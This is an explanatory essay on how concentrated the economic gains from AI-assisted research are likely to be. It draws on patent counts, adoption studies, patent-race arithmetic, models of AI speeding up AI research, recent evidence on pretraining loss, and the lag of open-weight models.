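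Miles Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, left in July 2026. He was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery start-up that had no name or product, according to *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026). Investors who buy a tenth of a company with no product are paying largely for the people in it. Most scientists cannot attract anything like this much money. In the TasteVal experiments, a model's attempt cost about 3% as much as an expert's, so employers have little reason to pay a premium for the skills those tests measured. Scientists who choose good problems, or who can run laboratory work that a model cannot, still have scarce skills to sell.

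## How concentrated are the gains, and how fast is that changing?

No company publishes how much of its profit comes from research that AI did. To see who is gaining, economists mostly count patents, which are public and name their owners. They count AI patents, meaning patents on AI technology itself, such as a new way of training a neural network, whether or not the inventors used AI. These counts usually miss other inventions made with AI, such as a battery material that a model found, because applicants don't have to say that they used AI. The counts therefore describe the companies that build AI tools much better than the companies that gain from using them.

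### Who owns the AI patents?

Even AI patents are hard to identify. In 2023 the American patent office released a dataset of millions of patents that software had classified as AI or not. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5% of the patents the software marked as AI were AI patents, and that it found only 37.5% of the true ones. They trained a newer language model on the office's hand-labelled examples and tested it on a fifth they had held back. In that test, 97.0% of the patents the model marked as AI were AI patents, and it found 91.3% of the true ones. The test included only 40 to 155 AI patents for each branch of AI they later studied, so the error rate across millions of patents could be higher.

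They then sorted 7.7 million American patents, granted from 1976 to 2023, and 5.4 million Chinese ones, granted from 2010 to 2023. From the early 1990s, a growing share of American AI patents went to the most active 1% of owners. That share peaked at just over 50% in the mid-2010s, while the top 1%'s share of other patents stayed fairly steady. But the share of the ten biggest owners of AI patents has slipped since about 2016. The trends in the two measures can differ because the top 1% includes more companies when more companies patent, such as 20 out of 2,000 but 100 out of 10,000. On these figures, a fairly large number of big companies together dominate AI patenting.

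IBM and Microsoft own the most American AI patents. Large incumbents lead the US field, as Fang and colleagues say, but half of the ten biggest owners are Japanese or Korean (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba). In China, Tencent and Baidu lead, and the top ten also includes the state electricity company and five universities. Fang and colleagues also call Chinese AI patenting more spread out geographically, which is true of the trend, but it is still more concentrated than American patenting. Places outside China's ten original centres now produce about 26% of its AI patents, up from 13%, while the equivalent US share is nearly 50% and has hardly changed since 2010.

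Investors seem to value AI patents highly. Fang and colleagues estimated each patent's worth from the unusual movement in its owner's share price around the day of the grant. On average, AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries and in all seven branches of AI they studied. However, the method multiplies the percentage rise in share price by the company's market value, so the same rise produces a much higher estimate for a Microsoft patent than for a small company's. Because giant companies own so many AI patents, part of the premium may come from the owners' size and not from the inventions.

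The ranking changes for generative AI, the branch that produces text, images and code. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 37,808 new inventions published in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. SoftBank, the largest owner, filed nearly all its inventions in 2023. The ten largest owners hold only about 14% of the generative AI inventions published since 2014. Inventors in China produced about three quarters of those published in 2024 and 2025. But only 9% of the 2025 inventions appeared in more than one country, which usually means the owner thought them worth the cost of filing abroad.

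IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026), which covers all of AI, ranks Samsung first in 2025 with 2,162 applications, about 1% of the 209,518 it counted worldwide. It counted 35 from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and none from DeepSeek or xAI. The companies whose models do the most advanced research barely appear in the patent counts, so a ranking led by SoftBank and Samsung is a poor guide to who will profit from that research.

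The totals don't agree either. WIPO counted more than 435,000 AI inventions published in 2025, over twice the number of applications IFI CLAIMS counted that year, although WIPO's figures draw on IFI CLAIMS's data. Fang and colleagues found 183,302 AI patents granted in China alone in 2023, while IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* uses IFI CLAIMS's count of 107,279 granted worldwide in 2025. Some of the difference comes from whether each group counts filings, publications or grants, but most of it must come from how broadly each defines AI. Comparing shares and trends within one count is safer than comparing totals from two.

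### Do companies that use AI invent more?

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a paper that had seemed to settle how concentrated the gains are, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not explain what it had found, citing privacy rules. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, had reported in late 2024 that a large American company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in waves chosen at random. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications, and that the best nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the work, and newspapers around the world covered it.

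The company in the paper was anonymous, so readers could not check that the experiment had happened. The paper also reported what people on every side of the debate had been missing, a randomised trial with large effects on real patents and a clear answer about who benefits. People still repeat its claim that AI helps the best scientists most, but the paper should not be used as evidence either way.

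A more reliable study, *AI and Productivity* by Acharya, Shao and Xu, uses public patent records and a commercial database of the software that companies have installed. It covers 2,600 listed American companies and the 791,040 successful patent applications they filed from 2011 to 2021. Of these companies, 518 installed an AI product in that period, the earliest in 2016. For each year, the study compares new adopters with companies that had not yet adopted, before and after the change. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Three years after adopting, the AI users were filing about 19% more patents than the comparison group, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

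Companies that bought AI may have been about to improve anyway. To deal with this, Acharya and colleagues also used each company's record, as of 2010, of hiring from universities with strong AI departments, and the results held up. Those hiring links made later adoption more likely but date from before most companies had any commercial use for AI.

The gains were no larger at big companies, companies with easy access to money, or high-tech companies. They were generally larger at companies with a narrow line of business, perhaps because they have more consistent data. Adopters also became 8.87% more productive relative to non-adopters. This was partly because non-adopters' productivity fell, as one would expect if adopters were taking business from them. After allowing for both changes, Acharya and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity across the economy by about 0.61% in a typical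 year after adoption.

This evidence stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the products it covers were mostly tools for building prediction software. The study counted a system in a retailer's warehouse the same as one in a laboratory. It measures invention by companies that use AI, which is more relevant here than the number of AI patents, but it cannot identify the individual patents that AI helped to produce.

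If AI helps small companies as much as large ones, how concentrated the gains are will depend on who uses it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare two surveys. The US Census Bureau, whose sample of 200,000 firms includes only a handful of large corporations, found about 17% using AI in March 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey, which heard mostly from large corporations, found 88% in November 2025. Baily and colleagues think most of the difference comes from who answered, which would mean large companies use AI far more than small ones. This source of concentration may fade if small companies adopt AI over the next few years.

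### The arithmetic of coming first

By then the larger companies may own many of the patents. Under patent law and the priority rule, a company that makes a discovery second gets almost nothing, so its gains depend on how often it comes first.

Around 1980 the economists Glenn Loury, and then Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, analysed patent races by treating discovery as a matter of luck at a steady rate. Suppose each of *k* rival laboratories has the same constant rate of discovery, λ. The chance that a given rival has found nothing by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), so the chance that none of them has is e^(−*k*λ*t*). A leader who works *m* times as fast makes the discovery around time *t* with probability density *m*λe^(−*m*λ*t*). The leader wins if it makes the discovery while every rival is still empty-handed. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all possible times gives

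∫ *m*λe^(−(*m* + *k*)λ*t*) d*t* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

With four rivals, the results are as follows.

| Leader's speed | Leader's chance of being first | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rivals | 20% | 20% |
| 5 times as fast | 56% | 11% |
| 20 times as fast | 83% | 4% |

The leader's share of the prizes equals its share of the group's total research speed. When the leader is 20 times as fast, each rival earns about a fifth of what it used to, even though none of them has become slower. If funders paid every laboratory for whatever it found, whether or not it was first, one laboratory's speed would not reduce the others' earnings.

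The leader's reward can also be out of proportion to its contribution. If each rival working alone would need five years on average, the four of them together would need about 15 months. So when the leader wins, it gets a patent that may last 20 years for an invention the rivals would have produced an average of 15 months later.

Most discoveries take many steps, and luck matters less over many steps than in one. If one laboratory is 20% faster than another, it wins 55% of the time when a discovery takes a single lucky step, about 65% when it takes ten steps in a row, and about 90% when it takes a hundred. A laboratory with a small but steady advantage in speed can win nearly all the prizes if the work is long and predictable. AI could make research more predictable, because a company can run the same search with thousands of agents.

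Cheap AI also brings in more competitors, which lowers the leader's chance of winning. A laboratory that is 20 times as fast wins only 17% of the time if it faces 100 small teams instead of four. If the rivals can rent the same model as the leader, much of its advantage disappears. How far AI concentrates the rewards of research therefore depends on how long the leader can keep a better model to itself, and on how many others have one that is nearly as good.

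### Can a lead feed on itself?

A leader would pull further ahead if its AI sped up the research that produces better AI. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what might happen to growth if machines did more and more of the research. A simplified version of their reasoning starts from

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*/*A*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research, *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the number of researchers. Progress then continues at a steady rate only if that number keeps rising. If AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A* itself, and the growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

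Progress then speeds up if *β* is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. Suppose the technology takes 12 months to double for the first time. If *β* is 0.5, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into the first 41 months. If *β* is 1.5, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, even though AI is doing all the work.

No real process doubles infinitely often, and Aghion, Jones and Jones gave one of the main reasons. When a job needs many different tasks, progress depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

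1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*m*)

times as fast. With 80% of the work going 20 times as fast, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by a factor of 4.2. Even an infinitely fast AI could only raise that to 5. In the race against four rivals, a speed-up of 4.2 wins 51% of the time instead of 83%.

In AI research, running experiments may be the hardest task to speed up, because it requires chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of their statistical model and got opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and computing power are substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the version that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models,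 they are complements, so extra researchers would mostly have to wait for chips. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reveal enough about how a full-sized AI model will behave, and data from four companies over ten years cannot settle that.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists work through a series of simple models of AI speeding up AI research. A July note from METR (2026) introduces the work, with a stated interest in forecasting whether the recent rapid growth in AI's capabilities will accelerate. But a model of how fast AI improves doesn't by itself show who gets ahead. If each company's advances stay inside the company, a low *β* means that an early lead grows. If advances leak out through publications, departing staff or copying, everyone's *A* rises together and the leader gains much less.

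### OpenAI's sudden acceleration

The most striking recent evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measure in a different unit. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that agreeing on shared safety measures was more urgent.

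Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A company that can improve its models seven times as fast as before might soon leave behind any competitors that can't do the same.

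The steep part of the line rests on just a few models spanning less than a year, and loss measures only the first stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because OpenAI had given o3 much more reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so the two curves can't show which company is ahead.

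The bend may also reflect OpenAI making up lost ground. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train successfully at a larger scale. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, using computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know this but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

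Other measures also show acceleration, but less of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures in April by fitting different curves to each and checking how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of Anthropic's speed-up, though METR had no decisive evidence.

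Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, doubts that AI was the cause. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on Epoch's index separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, with Anthropic catching up to OpenAI and passing it, so the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, so nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

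That history is the best available evidence on whether leads compound, and so far they have not. If being ahead had sped up OpenAI's research much, Anthropic should have found it hard to overtake. But AI did little of the research for most of that period, so the evidence is a weaker guide to 2027. The lead also passed between two of the richest AI companies, so the change did not let in newcomers.

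### A few months behind

Everyone else can use models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. WIPO credits Meta's Llama models, and then DeepSeek's in early 2025, with letting many more companies and researchers build on advanced AI. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average on its index of benchmark results. The gap in late 2026 is still a matter of months. First Proof's test of Kimi K3 showed a wider gap on hard research problems. The true gap is also wider than comparisons of released models suggest, because companies use their best models privately before releasing them.

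How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the models are improving. The table gives the leader's chance of beating four rivals who all use older models, assuming that a laboratory's research speed rises at the same rate as its models' efficiency in the TasteVal experiments. This assumption favors the leader. Efficiency in those experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

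| How far behind the rivals are | Models double every 14 months | Models double every 3 months | Every 3 months, but AI speeds up only half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 33% | 25% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| 12 months | 31% | 80% | 32% |

With no lag, the leader would win 20% of the time. At the old rate of progress, being a year behind didn't reduce the rivals' chances much. At the new rate, a leader six months ahead wins as often as all four rivals combined. So the rewards could become more concentrated even if open-weight models stayed as many months behind as they are now. The last column shows how much a bottleneck protects the rivals. If AI can't speed up half of the work, even a year's lead helps the leader about as much as it did at the old rate.

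*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks all the low apples. Each new model is a taller robot that can reach a new band of apples. If only the first finder is rewarded, a company that has the tallest robot for three months can pick the whole band before its competitors have robots as tall. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October look like an example of this. The argument is weaker if picking is expensive, or if the band contains more apples than one company can pick in three months.

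Most problems cost little to solve, but some, such as Navier–Stokes, cost a great deal. The price of a given quality of work falls quickly. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that, until 2024, better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. At that rate, a follower two years behind pays an eighth of what the leader paid to train a model of the same size. They also calculate that the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by an average of 24% a year from 2007 to 2024.

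However, staying in front costs more every year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend an estimated $741 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by IFI CLAIMS. By July the five had borrowed $159 billion that year, compared with $17 billion in all of 2024. Very few companies can raise that much money, so the likely result is a small group of leaders that overtake one another and a very large group close behind with cheap access to slightly older models.

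The leaders' knowledge may also be getting harder to copy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. A company can keep a carefully built dataset on its own computers, whereas methods tend to spread through papers and people who change jobs. The experiment used only public data and small models, though, so it can't show how much of a leader's advantage comes from private data.

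### How long the money takes

Models improve in months, but most of the money from research arrives over years, after someone has tested the idea and built something with it. Baily and colleagues think generative AI is probably what economists call an invention in the method of invention, like the microscope, which makes all later research more efficient. They expect a noticeable rise in productivity but give several reasons why it could be slow. Companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a general-purpose technology, and that can take decades. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity from information technology came about fifty years later. If the forecasts behind the new data centres prove wrong, the companies that built them will be left with expensive buildings that have few other uses.

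The gains will therefore concentrate faster in some fields than in others. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer can check a result within hours, so a company with a better model can collect the rewards almost as fast as it can produce results. In those fields, the leader's chance of winning may be near the high end of the table. Materials and chemicals take longer because someone has to make a sample and then produce the material by the tonne.

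Medicine is unusual because the patent comes at the start and the profit at the end. Suppose that finding a molecule takes one year and testing it takes nine. A company that finds molecules 20 times as fast would save about 11 months out of ten years, so it would reach patients only slightly before a rival that started on the same day. It would still have an 83% chance of finding the molecule first and so getting the patent. The winner would then need nine years of tests, and most of the companies that can afford them were already large before they used AI. A few months' lead in AI models may therefore do more to expand the drug pipelines of established companies than to create new companies.
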